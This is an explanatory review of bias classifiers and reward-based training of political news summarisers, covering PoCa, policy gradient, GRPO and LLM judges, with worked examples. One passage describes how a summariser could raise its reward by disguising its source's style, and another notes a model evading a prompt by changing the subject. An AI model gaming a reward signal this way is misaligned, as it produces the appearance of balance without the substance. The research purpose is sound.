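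Scores for sentences and for whole articles are not interchangeable. Chatterjee and Bauer (2026), in *Beyond Ideological Similarity*, cite earlier work showing that bias in articles, paragraphs and sentences is not a single quantity. In their own tests, single sentences were hard to classify. They trained RoBERTa on news sentences in which annotators had marked loaded wording and slanted selection of facts. The model missed 47% of the sentences with loaded wording and wrongly flagged 13% of those without it. For slanted selection, it missed 39% and wrongly flagged 20%.

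Ghosh and colleagues report much better results on a different set of about 4,000 sentences. Their classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.926, compared with 0.836 for an earlier one. Macro-F1 balances missed cases against false alarms for each class, then averages over the classes, and a perfect score is 1. Summaries of political news can hardly avoid terms like "Democratic socialism", but in one example the earlier classifier flagged a neutral sentence about a politician who had embraced that term, apparently because of the term itself.

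### The AllSides articles and the unseen-outlet test

Lei and colleagues trained their political classifier on the dataset from *We Can Detect Your Bias* (Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2020). It has 34,737 articles from 73 outlets on 109 topics, collected from AllSides, the website that also supplied the NeuS articles. Of these, 34.6% are labelled "left", 28.1% "centre" and 37.3% "right". The files that Baly and colleagues released contain somewhat more, about 37,550 articles. AllSides labels individual articles using blind surveys, editorial reviews and reader feedback. "Centre" means a centrist political position, so the label does not cover sports reports and other non-political articles.

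Only 1,080 articles, or 3.11%, have a label that differs from their outlet's. A classifier could therefore get nearly every article right by identifying the outlet from its house style and assigning the outlet's label, without learning anything about slant. Baly and colleagues removed the names of authors and outlets from the text, but they suspected that enough clues remained to identify the outlet.

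The researchers trained classifiers in two ways and tested them on the same 1,200 articles, 100 from each of 12 outlets. In the first, the training and validation data included other articles from those outlets. In the second, the data included no articles from them.

| Method | Accuracy, outlets seen in training | Accuracy, outlets not seen |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the commonest label | 41.67% | 41.67% |
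| LSTM (an older type of network) | 66.17% | 32.30% |
| BERT | 79.83% | 36.75% |

On articles from unfamiliar outlets, BERT was less accurate than a rule that gives every article the same label. It scored higher than the rule on macro-F1, 0.355 to 0.196, because the rule never identifies two of the three classes. The classifier for familiar outlets was trained on about 17% more articles, but that difference is too small to explain why its accuracy was 43 percentage points higher.

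Baly and colleagues then trained BERT to identify which of 73 outlets had published each article. It was right 80.12% of the time, compared with 10.21% for always choosing the most common outlet. If a classifier identified outlets this reliably and gave each article its outlet's usual label, it would be right about 78% of the time, even without counting lucky guesses. That is close to BERT's 79.83% on familiar outlets, so recognising outlets could account for almost all of its apparent skill.

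Later tests with BERT on versions of the same data also showed a large drop, though usually a smaller one. Kamal, Hartford and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Unbiased News Article Representations*, chose the unseen outlets at random and measured 74.9% accuracy on a random split and 51.6% on unseen outlets. Hong, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Structure and Style*, trained BERT 20 times and tested it on two groups of 12 unseen outlets. Its average macro-F1 was 0.42 on one group and 0.51 on the other. The result evidently depends on which outlets researchers leave out of training. The 36.75% from Baly and colleagues, who trained each model only once, is at the low end.

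The classifier that Lei and colleagues used for their reward had an F1 of 0.886. They do not report whether its test articles came from outlets in its training data. Sorting articles into two classes is easier than sorting them into three, so the drops above may overstate how far its score would fall on new outlets. A closer comparison is the BERT classifier in *Engagement vs. Commitment* (2026), which separated left from right and scored 0.938 on data like its training articles but 0.746 on 99 articles from two new outlets.

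### Making the classifier ignore the outlet

Baly and colleagues tried two ways to stop BERT from relying on the outlet. The first, adversarial training, adds a second classifier that tries to name the outlet from the encoder's output. Training adjusts the encoder so that the political classifier does well and the outlet classifier does badly, by minimising

L_politics − λ L_outlet

where each L is a classifier's error and λ sets the importance of hiding the outlet. The best value of λ was 0.7, which raised accuracy on unseen outlets from 36.75% to 46.22%.

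The second method, triplet loss, prepares the encoder before it learns the labels. Each triplet has an anchor article a, an article p with the same leaning from a different outlet, and an article n with a different leaning from the same outlet as a. All three cover the same topic. If D is the distance between two articles' encodings and ε is a small margin, training minimises

max(D(a, p) − D(a, n) + ε, 0)

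This loss falls to zero once the article that shares the anchor's politics is closer to the anchor, by at least the margin, than the article that shares its outlet. Accuracy rose to 51.41%, the best result from article text alone. However, the method has little data to draw on. The anchor (a) and the article from the same outlet (n) must have different political labels, so every triplet must include at least one of the 1,080 exceptions. Baly and colleagues sampled 35,017 triplets, so the same few exceptions must have appeared many times.

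Adding information about the outlet produced a larger gain. A classifier given only the Twitter biographies of an outlet's followers, without any article text, predicted an article's leaning with 62.69% accuracy. Combining the biographies with the text and triplet loss raised accuracy to 72.00%. A reward can't use this information, because a generated summary has no outlet or followers.

### Tests on unfamiliar kinds of text

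Volf and Simko tested classifiers on a wider range of text than news articles from new outlets. They gathered 12 collections of political texts, including articles, tweets, podcast descriptions and statements written by GPT-4. They used ten of these for training, leaving out one collection at a time and testing on it, and then trained final models on all ten. The table shows F1 scores, as percentages, for DeBERTa V3 large, the encoder that did best on the collections left out of training.

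| Collection | Average length in words | Classes | Left out of training | Included in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllSides articles | 1,084 | 3 | 64.3 | 89.0 |
| BIGNEWSBLN news articles | 557 | 3 | 52.0 | 88.6 |
| Qbias news texts | 66 | 3 | 42.3 | 57.9 |
| Short statements by GPT-4 | 11 | 3 | 46.0 | 86.9 |
| Podcast descriptions | 101 | 2 | 91.2 | 99.8 |
| Longer statements by GPT-4 | 62 | 2 | 96.2 | 99.6 |
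| Politicians' tweets | 18 | 2 | 71.3 | 82.1 |

Random guessing would score about 33 with three classes and 50 with two. The model scored lower on each collection when that collection was left out of its training. The result for AllSides articles looks better than the 51% accuracy on unseen outlets, but the other collections include news from many outlets and may well share some with AllSides. Volf and Simko acknowledge that their final models may still have learned outlets' styles.

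Shortness alone does not make a text hard to classify. The podcast descriptions and longer GPT-4 statements are short, and the model classified them almost perfectly, though with only two classes. The podcasts are openly partisan, and GPT-4 wrote its statements to express a given ideology. The model struggled with Qbias, a collection of short news texts whose politics are presumably less explicit, even after training on it. Of the seven collections, Qbias is probably the most similar to news summaries.

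Classifiers also make more errors on subjects that were not in their training data. Chatterjee and Bauer tested RoBERTa on tweets labelled left, centre or right, on subjects such as military force and diplomatic strategy. It gave the opposite label to 33% of the left and right tweets when their subjects had appeared in training and to 62% when they had not, although the rate varied widely between subjects. Labelling a left-leaning text "centre" weakens the reward, but labelling it "right" trains the summariser in the wrong direction. A classifier trained a few years ago will have this problem with any issue that has entered politics since.

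### Large language models as classifiers

A large language model can label an article without special training, so it has one less opportunity to learn outlets' styles. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) tested nine such models on 12,000 AllSides articles, split equally between left, centre and right. Each model received the same instructions and a few labelled examples, followed by an article's title and text.

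| Model | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.462 | 48.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.448 | 47.5% |
| Grok 4 | 0.398 | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.397 | 40.8% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.380 | 39.6% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.299 | 33.5% |

The weakest model in the table matched the AllSides labels about as often as guessing would, which is a third of the time. The best model did about as well as BERT with triplet loss did on unseen outlets (a macro-F1 of 0.483), although the test articles were different. Newer models may do better, but better general reasoning won't necessarily bring a model's answers closer to one website's labels.

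Most of the models, including all the commercial ones, chose "centre" too often. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training may make models cautious about political judgements. They saw a similar pull towards the centre when the models wrote summaries with a prescribed slant. But some of the "centre" answers counted as errors may be reasonable. Almost all AllSides labels match the outlet's label, so a plain report in a left-leaning newspaper is probably labelled "left", though a reader who saw only the text might also call it "centre". Kennedy and colleagues treat the labels as a practical reference, not as the truth.

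### Why summaries are hard to score

A summary differs from the articles in a classifier's training data in at least three ways. It is much shorter, so the classifier has fewer clues and each word affects the score more. A machine wrote it, probably in a more uniform style than any newsroom's. And it may draw on several outlets, whereas each training article came from one outlet and had one label.

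The last difference matters most if the classifier has learned to recognise outlets. Suppose a summary takes its account of the minimum-wage vote from a conservative newspaper because that article was the clearest. Even if the facts and wording are neutral, traces of the newspaper's style could raise the polarity score. Rewording the same facts would then lower the score, so the summariser would earn a reward for disguising its source.

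A balanced summary also tends to quote people on both sides. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) compared human and machine labels on headlines and Facebook posts about the war between Israel and Hamas. The models relied heavily on positive and negative words and had trouble separating a quoted speaker's views from the writer's. A classifier with this weakness could score a summary by its most strongly worded quotation. The effect may be smaller for American domestic politics, which the study did not cover.

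The proportional target has a further problem because it subtracts one polarity score from another. The NeuS input articles come from the same source as the classifier's training data, so their scores are probably fairly reliable, but the summary's score is much less reliable. If the articles average 0.50 and a perfectly proportional summary scores 0.65 only because the classifier scores short texts inaccurately, the summariser is penalised 0.15 for the classifier's error.

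More training does not average such errors away, because the classifier gives the same text the same score every time. A phrase that it scores wrongly brings the same undeserved reward or penalty whenever it appears. If the classifier places every summary 0.1 too far to the right, a summariser that fully meets the midpoint target of 0.5 will settle at a true position of 0.4. A classifier that labels text "centre" too often causes a different problem. If it gives a slanted summary and a balanced one the same score of 0.5, both receive the same reward, so training does not favour the balanced one.

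Accuracy on articles is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will make a good reward. Training depends on differences between possible summaries of the same event, such as one that includes the restaurant association's forecast and one that leaves it out. A classifier could sort articles by outlet almost perfectly and still rank these two summaries in the wrong order. Researchers could run a more relevant test by having readers from both parties rank several summaries of the same articles by slant, then checking how often the classifier agrees. The test should use events and outlets absent from the classifier's training data, and researchers would need to repeat it on summaries written late in the summariser's training, because its style may have changed by then.

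## Training a summariser with a classifier's score as the reward

Before anyone trained a political summariser this way, researchers had used bias classifiers as rewards to train models that continue a text from a short opening and models that rewrite biased sentences.

### Steering GPT-2 as it writes

In *Mitigating Political Bias in Language Models Through Reinforced Calibration*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021; not the *P3SUM* team) tried to reduce political bias in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 continues the text it is given, and its continuations often took a political side. For instance, it continued an opening about marijuana with an argument for legalisation.

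The researchers corrected each text as GPT-2 wrote it, without retraining the model. GPT-2 writes one token at a time, after computing a probability for every token that could come next. Before each choice, the system made 15 small adjustments to the internal values behind these probabilities, to try to raise a reward.

One version of the reward used two lists of 250 words, one typical of liberal news outlets and one of conservative outlets. It favoured tokens whose meanings were far from both lists and equally far from each. The other version used a bias classifier. If q is the probability that the classifier gives to whichever side it finds more likely, the reward for a token is

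−log q

The reward is 0.11 when the classifier is 90% sure that a summary favours one side, and it reaches its maximum of 0.69 when q is 0.5, meaning the classifier considers both sides equally likely. The classifier version therefore trains the summariser towards the midpoint between the two sides.

Used alone, such a reward could ruin the writing, because a classifier may be as undecided about nonsense as it is about balanced prose. The system therefore subtracted a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the adjusted probabilities move away from GPT-2's original ones. At each step it maximised

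λ × reward − KL

where λ sets the strength of the correction. When the KL term rose above twice a chosen level, the system halved λ. When the term fell below half that level, the system doubled λ.

A second classifier then scored the finished texts. "Indirect bias" is the distance between the scores for texts about one group, such as states that vote Democratic, and the scores for texts about all groups. "Direct bias" is how much that distance differs between openings that mention Democrats and openings that mention Republicans. The table gives averages for openings about gender, location and policy topics, along with ratings from 170 readers on scales of 1 to 7.

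| Version | Indirect bias | Direct bias | Perplexity | Bias, rated by readers | Readability, rated by readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 1.313 | 1.074 | 28.72 | 4.72 | 4.33 |
| Word-list reward | 0.631 | 0.590 | 63.67 | 4.15 | 4.46 |
| Classifier reward | 0.339 | 0.289 | 62.45 | 4.25 | 4.93 |

The classifier reward cut indirect bias by 74%, but readers' ratings of bias fell by only about half a point. The word-list version had almost twice as much indirect bias as the classifier version, yet readers rated it slightly less biased.

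Part of the gap may come from the second classifier, which was trained on the same collection of articles as the reward classifier and so could share its mistakes. The collection covers only ten outlets and labels each article by its outlet, so both classifiers may have relied on house style. The measures also test whether slant depends on the subject, not whether a text is neutral, so a model that wrote equally liberal text about every state would have no indirect bias by these measures.

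Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and a high value usually indicates awkward writing. Perplexity more than doubled after correction, yet readers found the corrected texts at least as readable as the originals. This may be because the language models used to measure it were trained on GPT-2's uncorrected output, so any departure from that output would raise perplexity. For policy topics, even the weakest correction (λ = 0.1) raised perplexity from 31 to 74 while lowering indirect bias only from 0.78 to 0.68. Stronger corrections lowered bias further, with little additional rise in perplexity.

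### Rewriting biased sentences

Madanagopal and Caverlee (2023), in *Reinforced Sequence Training based Subjective Bias Correction*, trained models to rewrite biased sentences in neutral language, whether or not the bias was political. They started with about 204,000 pairs of Wikipedia sentences, each showing the text before and after an editor removed wording that broke the site's neutrality rule.

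A model can learn from such pairs by imitation, but it will also learn the editors' mistakes. More than 5% of the edits had nothing to do with bias. When a sentence contained several biased phrases, the corrected version was still biased more than 15% of the time. Madanagopal and Caverlee therefore used imitation only as a first stage, followed by reinforcement learning with a bias classifier. The classifier was trained on Wikipedia and other kinds of writing, including political speech and product reviews. Its training required only sentences labelled biased or unbiased, which are easier to collect than matched pairs.

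Their reward added together three weighted scores:

- Neutrality was a classifier's estimate of whether the new sentence was free of bias.
- Similarity measured whether the new sentence kept the original's meaning.
- Fluency was another classifier's estimate of whether the sentence was grammatical.

The neutrality score depends only on the new sentence, so a model could raise it by deleting everything contentious. The similarity score is meant to discourage this. An ordinary similarity measure would also penalise the intended change of tone, so the researchers trained their own measure on the Wikipedia pairs to be insensitive to tone.

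For BART, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, average neutrality rose from 52.5 after imitation to 66.5 after reinforcement learning, on a scale of 0 to 100. It reached 61.2 when the reward came from a classifier trained only on Wikipedia. The editors' own corrections scored 92.1. However, the classifier that measured neutrality appears to have also provided the reward for the 66.5 model, which favours that model over the other two versions of BART.

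Ten human judges saw a smaller improvement. They compared each rewritten sentence with the original on a scale from −2 (the original is more biased) to 2 (the new version is more biased). The average fell only from −0.42 to −0.49 for BART, but from −0.22 to −0.48 for an older type of model.

Adding the similarity and fluency scores to a reward based on neutrality alone raised BART's score for closeness in meaning to the editors' versions from 82.2 to 94.7, and left neutrality unchanged. But the closeness score is an average, and individual sentences could still go badly wrong. The trained BART model changed "They promote the false perception that evolution is a theory in crisis" to "They promote the perception that evolution is in crisis among minorities." This removed the word "false", which was accurate, and added a claim about minorities that was not in the original.

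### Supervised training in polarity calibration

Lei and colleagues applied a similar reward to summaries. They presented their method, polarity calibration, at a computational linguistics conference in June 2024, and called the resulting summariser PoCa. Its reward also has three parts, but the political part compares the summary with the input texts instead of scoring the summary alone.

Training has two stages. The first is supervised training, here meaning fine-tuning on human summaries. Lei and colleagues started from flan-T5-large, a Google language model that had already learned to follow written instructions. For political news, the model received the three articles of each NeuS training triplet as one long text, x, and learned to give a high probability to each word of the AllSides expert's summary. The loss that training reduces is

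L = −Σ log π(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}, x)

Here y_t is the t-th word of the expert's summary, and π is the probability the model assigns to that word given the articles and the preceding words. The loss is the same −log p penalty used for the classifier, summed over every word in the summary. Lei and colleagues train the model for ten passes through the data and call the result the base summariser.

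This loss weights every word equally, so a model that gets most of the expert's words right but leaves out the clause with the minority view receives only a small penalty. The second stage therefore adds a reward based on the political balance of the whole summary.

### Sampling and scoring a summary

One round of the second stage works as follows:

1. The summariser reads a set of articles and samples a summary, drawing each word at random according to its own probabilities.
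2. Three reward models score the summary for polarity, similarity to the articles, and fluency.
3. A weighted sum turns the scores into one reward.
4. The policy-gradient rule uses the reward to adjust the summariser's parameters.

The reward is

R = α R_P + β R_C + γ R_L

The polarity part is the distance from the proportional target, with a minus sign:

R_P = −|polarity(y) − polarity(x)|

Here y is the sampled summary and polarity(x) is the articles' average. R_P is 0 for a perfect match and −1 for the largest possible mismatch. R_C (similarity to the articles) and R_L (fluency) both run from 0 to 1. All three scores come from RoBERTa models, each trained on different data:

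| Part of the reward | What the model learned from | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| R_P, polarity | AllSides articles labelled liberal or conservative | α = 1.0 |
| R_C, similarity | STS-B, pairs of texts that people rated for similarity of meaning | β = 0.5 |
| R_L, fluency | CoLA, about 10,700 English sentences labelled for grammatical correctness | γ = 0.2 |

On their own test data, the similarity model's scores correlated at 0.91 with human ratings, and the fluency model was right 85% of the time. Both tests are easier than what PoCa requires. STS-B consists of pairs of single sentences, whereas PoCa compares a whole summary with three news articles. STS-B also wasn't designed to disregard tone, so replacing a loaded phrase such as "rammed through" with "passed" might slightly lower R_C. Madanagopal and Caverlee had built their own similarity measure to avoid this problem.

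The weights determine how much content a summary can lose in exchange for a better polarity score. If the summary's polarity moves 0.1 closer to that of the inputs, R rises by 0.1. Similarity would have to fall by 0.2, or fluency by 0.5, to cancel that gain. The reward still needs to protect content to some degree, because training on product reviews with the polarity reward alone made the summaries less similar to the human-written ones.

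### The policy-gradient update

Supervised training calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss. This does not work for the reward, because the reward models score only the words the summariser chose. A tiny change in a parameter shifts the probabilities of words slightly, but the chosen words either stay the same or change abruptly, so the score does not change gradually with the parameters.

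Policy gradient avoids the problem by adjusting the probability of the whole sampled summary. Its rule is

∇J(θ) = E[R ∇ log π_θ(y | x)]

where θ stands for the summariser's parameters, J is the average reward that training tries to raise, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the summariser writes summary y for articles x. The symbol ∇ denotes the direction in which to change the parameters to increase a quantity fastest, and E denotes an average over sampled summaries. In practice, the summariser samples a summary, and training moves the parameters a small step in the direction that makes this summary more likely. The step is larger when the reward is larger. Lei and colleagues set the learning rate, which scales every step, to a tenth of its starting value in the first stage.

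The rule uses only a number from the reward models, so researchers can replace the models without changing the rule. More recent work, such as *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, gets the number from large language models acting as judges.

A single number for a whole summary is a crude signal, however. If one loaded verb causes a low polarity reward, the rule applies that reward to every word in the summary. Training has to isolate the verb's effect by comparing many samples, some with the verb and some without it. Madanagopal and Caverlee instead estimated a reward for each word. Their model completed the sentence after every word, and the word's reward was the change in the completed sentence's score. This is more precise but requires writing and scoring many more sentences.

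### One update with invented scores

The four minimum-wage articles had an average polarity of 0.35. Suppose the summariser could write either of two summaries of them. Summary A focuses on the restaurant association's warning about jobs. Summary B mostly covers the expected rise in pay and mentions the warning briefly. The scores below are invented, and all three weights are 1 to keep the sums simple.

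| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity score | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Distance from the inputs (0.35) | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Polarity reward, R_P | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Similarity reward, R_C | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Fluency reward, R_L | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Total reward, R | 1.50 | 1.60 |

Summary A is more similar to the articles, but B earns the higher total because its polarity is much closer to theirs.

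A real summariser could write an enormous number of different summaries. To make the update easy to follow, suppose that A and B are the only two, that each has a probability of 50%, and that the summariser has just two parameters, a and b. Both start at 0, and the probability of B is

π(B) = e^b / (e^a + e^b)

With a learning rate of 1, if the summariser samples A, the rule adds 1.50 × 0.5 = 0.75 to a and subtracts 0.75 from b. If it samples B, the rule adds 1.60 × 0.5 = 0.80 to b and subtracts 0.80 from a. Each summary comes up half the time, so the average change is −0.025 for a and +0.025 for b. This change raises the probability of B from 50% to about 51.2%, and over many updates B becomes the usual summary.

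Training makes B more likely only on average. Because both rewards are positive, a round in which the summariser samples A makes A more likely, even though A is the worse summary. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this kind of noise as a common problem with simple policy-gradient methods, which estimate the average from a few samples.

The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, often the average of earlier rewards, before each update. *Back to Basics* (2024) gives the rule in this form:

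∇J(θ) = E[(R − baseline) ∇ log π_θ(y | x)]

With a baseline of 1.55, A's reward becomes −0.05 and B's becomes +0.05. Sampling either summary now subtracts 0.025 from a and adds 0.025 to b, so every round moves the summariser towards B. The average change is the same as before. Lei and colleagues' rule for PoCa has no baseline.

PoCa's real weights would favour B more strongly. A's reward would be −0.25 + 0.40 + 0.19 = 0.34, and B's would be −0.05 + 0.35 + 0.19 = 0.49. The gap grows from 0.10 to 0.15 because A's advantage in similarity counts for half as much.

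If the researchers chose the midpoint target instead and kept the same summaries, classifier and update rule, the result would reverse. A and B are both 0.10 away from 0.5, so they would earn the same polarity reward. With all weights at 1, A would then score higher on similarity alone, 1.65 to 1.55, and training would make A more likely.

### Results on political news

Lei and colleagues tested PoCa on the NeuS test triplets. The table shows the average distance between a summary's polarity and that of its articles, and the root mean squared distance, which gives extra weight to large errors. It also includes three older systems for comparison. Lower is better for both measures.

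| Summaries | Average distance | Root mean squared distance | Rouge-1 | Rouge-2 | Rouge-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts at AllSides | 0.1517 | 0.1984 | – | – | – |
| LexRank (extractive) | 0.1838 | 0.2282 | 38.68 | 15.94 | 25.66 |
| Pegasus | 0.2344 | 0.2810 | 37.33 | 16.02 | 25.54 |
| Model from the NeuS paper | 0.1666 | 0.2172 | 39.09 | 18.93 | 29.73 |
| Base summariser | 0.1613 | 0.2162 | 43.83 | 20.75 | 31.75 |
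| PoCa | 0.1389 | 0.1834 | 43.68 | 20.70 | 31.98 |

The reward reduced the average distance from 0.1613 to 0.1389, about 14%. The root mean squared distance fell by about 15%, so the improvement was not confined to summaries that were already close to their inputs. The base summariser and the NeuS paper's model were both trained on the AllSides experts' summaries, and both produced summaries much closer to their inputs than Pegasus did, which was trained on a different collection of news summaries. Training on the experts' summaries may therefore have reduced the distance more than the reward did, although differences between the underlying models could also explain part of the gap.

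PoCa's summaries even scored closer to the average of their input articles than the experts' summaries did. This doesn't mean they are better summaries, because the experts were trying to write a fair account of the event and had no reason to match a classifier's average for three articles. A summariser that imitated the experts perfectly would have an average distance of 0.1517, so the reward brought PoCa closer than it could have got by learning from their summaries. Lei and colleagues asked people to rate only the summaries of product reviews, so we don't know whether readers would notice the difference.

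The Rouge scores check whether the summaries kept their content. Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), defined this family of measures, which count how much of a human reference summary reappears in a machine's summary:

Rouge-N = matching sequences of N words / all sequences of N words in the reference

Rouge-1 counts single words and Rouge-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. Rouge-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. Researchers usually multiply the results by 100.

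In one of Lin's examples, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" both contain three of the reference's four words, so each has a Rouge-1 score of 75. Both also contain one of its three pairs of adjacent words ("the gunman"), so each has a Rouge-2 score of 33. Only Rouge-L gives them different scores, 75 for the first and 50 for the second, because it accounts for word order across the sentence.

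PoCa's Rouge-1 score was 43.68, compared with 43.83 for the base summariser, and none of the differences in Rouge scores was statistically significant. The reward evidently did not move the summaries far from the experts' wording. But a Rouge score would barely change if a summary lost a short clause about the minority view, and Lei and colleagues point out that a summary containing only the majority opinion can score well.

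*Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) reports that the original PoCa program continued to train on the reference summaries alongside the policy gradient in the second stage. This also helped keep Rouge steady, because it limits how far the summariser can move from the experts' style, much as a KL penalty keeps a model close to its starting point. But PoCa therefore received more ordinary training than the base summariser, so the reward may not account for the whole 14%. When Li and colleagues re-ran the method without this extra training, on reviews and tweets that had no reference summaries, the method made little difference to fairness.

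### Inputs that share a slant

PoCa uses the proportional target, so its reward penalises only slant that the summariser adds or removes. Suppose all four minimum-wage articles had scored 0.1. A summary that also scored 0.1 would receive the full polarity reward, while one at the midpoint would lose 0.4. The similarity reward would probably also be higher for the slanted summary, because repeating the articles' one-sided material makes a summary resemble them more closely.

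The product reviews illustrate this well, since many products have mostly favourable reviews. The reviews for one pair of hiking boots had an average score of 0.72, where 1 means positive. The base summariser's summary contained only praise and scored 0.98. PoCa's summary was still mostly praise but ended with a sentence about blisters, and it scored 0.77. This is clearly better for shoppers, because most buyers liked the boots and some had a complaint worth knowing about. The same behaviour is harder to defend in political news, where the mix of articles may be accidental.

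Replacing polarity(x) with 0.5 in the formula for R_P would adapt PoCa to the midpoint target without changing the rest of the training. But for the four articles that score 0.1, the polarity and similarity rewards would then conflict. Moving a summary from 0.1 to 0.5 would add 0.4 to its polarity reward. With PoCa's weights, this would raise the total reward unless similarity fell by more than 0.8 or fluency also fell. Training could therefore favour a summary that had lost most of its similarity to the articles, so the adapted method would need to give similarity a much larger weight.

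## Using a language model as the judge that gives the reward

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores text by following written instructions, whereas a bias classifier learns from labelled examples. The instructions describe what counts as slant and which score each degree of slant deserves. Researchers use the judge's score as the reward.

Researchers can use written instructions to have the judge make distinctions that outlet labels cannot teach, such as disregarding views that the writer only quotes or checking whether an argument is missing. If they change their minds about what "neutral" means, they can edit the instructions instead of collecting new labels. However, a large model has to grade every sampled output, which takes a lot of compute, and accuracy was poor in the tests by Kennedy and colleagues.

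The political experiments with this kind of reward trained models to answer questions, not to summarise articles. They are therefore indirect evidence about summarisers.

### Comparing outputs within a group

A judge's scores are hard to compare across subjects. Six out of ten might be a good score for a summary about abortion and a poor one for a summary about a road budget. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, avoids the problem by comparing only outputs written for the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it to train a model on mathematics problems. It works as follows:

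1. The model writes a group of G outputs for one prompt.
2. The judge gives each output a reward, r_1 to r_G.
3. Training turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the reward lies above or below the group's mean.
4. Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and outputs with negative advantages less likely.

The advantage of output i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

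where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards are spread. Suppose a summariser writes four summaries of the minimum-wage vote and a judge marks them out of ten (invented scores). The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 3.

| Summary | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives both forecasts in neutral words | 9 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Gives both, with more detail on pay | 7 | 1 | 0.33 |
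| Gives both, with more detail on job losses | 7 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Says the senate "rammed through" the rise | 1 | −5 | −1.67 |

The update makes the first three summaries more likely and the fourth much less likely. The group's mean is the baseline that PoCa's rule lacks. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model to predict the reward and uses its predictions as the baseline. That second model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so GRPO saves a lot of memory and computation by not needing it. Generating extra outputs uses up some of that saving. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question.

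GRPO also limits how far each update can go. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the output. Training maximises the average, over all tokens, of

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A] − β KL

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once a token's probability has moved that far in the rewarded direction, moving it further brings no gain. The last term is a KL penalty, as in the GPT-2 experiments, and β sets its strength.

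Subtracting the mean cancels some of a judge's errors. If the judge scored every summary of this story two points too low, the advantages would stay the same. But if it misclassified a conservative phrase as neutral, it would rank the summaries wrongly, and subtracting the mean would not correct the ranking.

Dividing by the standard deviation is more questionable. If the four rewards were 6.3, 6.1, 6.1 and 5.5, the advantages would be the same as in the table, even though the judge gave the summaries almost equal scores. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that GRPO therefore gives extra weight to prompts whose rewards are close together. With a subjective judge, some of those small differences will be noise.

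The same paper found that standard GRPO penalises long bad outputs less per word, because it divides by the number of tokens in each output. A bad output of 200 words receives half the penalty per word of one with 100 words. In experiments on mathematics, GRPO kept making answers longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. A version called Dr. GRPO, which drops both divisions, kept length under control and made wrong answers much shorter. This problem matters more for a summariser than for a mathematics model, because summaries are supposed to be short.

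When every output in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, leaves such groups out. Ties are likely when a judge can choose from only a few scores, and even more likely if it rates most texts as balanced.

### Whether group comparison makes training steadier

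GRPO works with any source of reward, including a fixed classifier. In *Multi-Reward GRPO Fine-Tuning for De-biasing Large Language Models*, Deng and Ji (2025) used it to reduce a language model's discrimination against regional, ethnic and occupational groups in China. Their reward combined a classifier's probability that an answer was neutral with measures of relevance, length, fluency and repetition. They raised the classifier's share of the total weight from a third early in training to almost two-thirds near the end, whereas PoCa kept its reward weights fixed.

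*BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of training methods, and it also concerns social bias. It compares GRPO, PPO and DPO by using each to train Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, learns from ready-made pairs of better and worse answers. For GRPO and PPO, the reward came from a small RoBERTa scorer trained on sentences that language models had rated.

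The standard deviation of the reward averaged 0.0668 during GRPO training and 0.1434 during PPO training. Reddy and colleagues attribute PPO's larger spread to its second model, which hardly improved at predicting the reward, so the baseline stayed poor. A low spread does not prove that the training signal is better, because a model that has learned to give every prompt the same safe reply would also earn very similar rewards.

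The benchmark results are stronger evidence. On one set of open-ended prompts, the average toxicity score fell from 0.0293 to 0.0140 with GRPO, compared with 0.0222 for DPO and 0.0268 for PPO. GRPO's score also fell as the group size increased, from 0.0243 with two outputs per prompt to 0.0124 with eight. But when Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment on a Llama model, all three methods worsened its score on a test of stereotyping.

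Some of the improvement may also not carry over to summarising. Given a social-media post that called the president a jihadist, the GRPO model changed the subject to a friend who had served in the army. Reddy and colleagues count this as a success, but a summariser that changed the subject would have failed.

### Political Consistency Training

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Long Phan, Devin Kim and colleagues describe Political Consistency Training, a method that combines GRPO with an LLM judge. They were looking for bias that is visible only when a model's responses on two comparable subjects are read side by side. For example, GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and blamed particular governments and extremist movements.

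Their test uses 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. The model has to describe or argue that each subject is good, bad, right or wrong, in five different phrasings, which makes 1,000 pairs of requests. An LLM judge then produces two measures:

- For sentiment consistency, the judge reads both answers in a pair and decides whether the difference in their treatment shows no bias, slight bias or frequent bias.
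- For helpfulness consistency, it grades each answer separately on how fully it does what the user asked.

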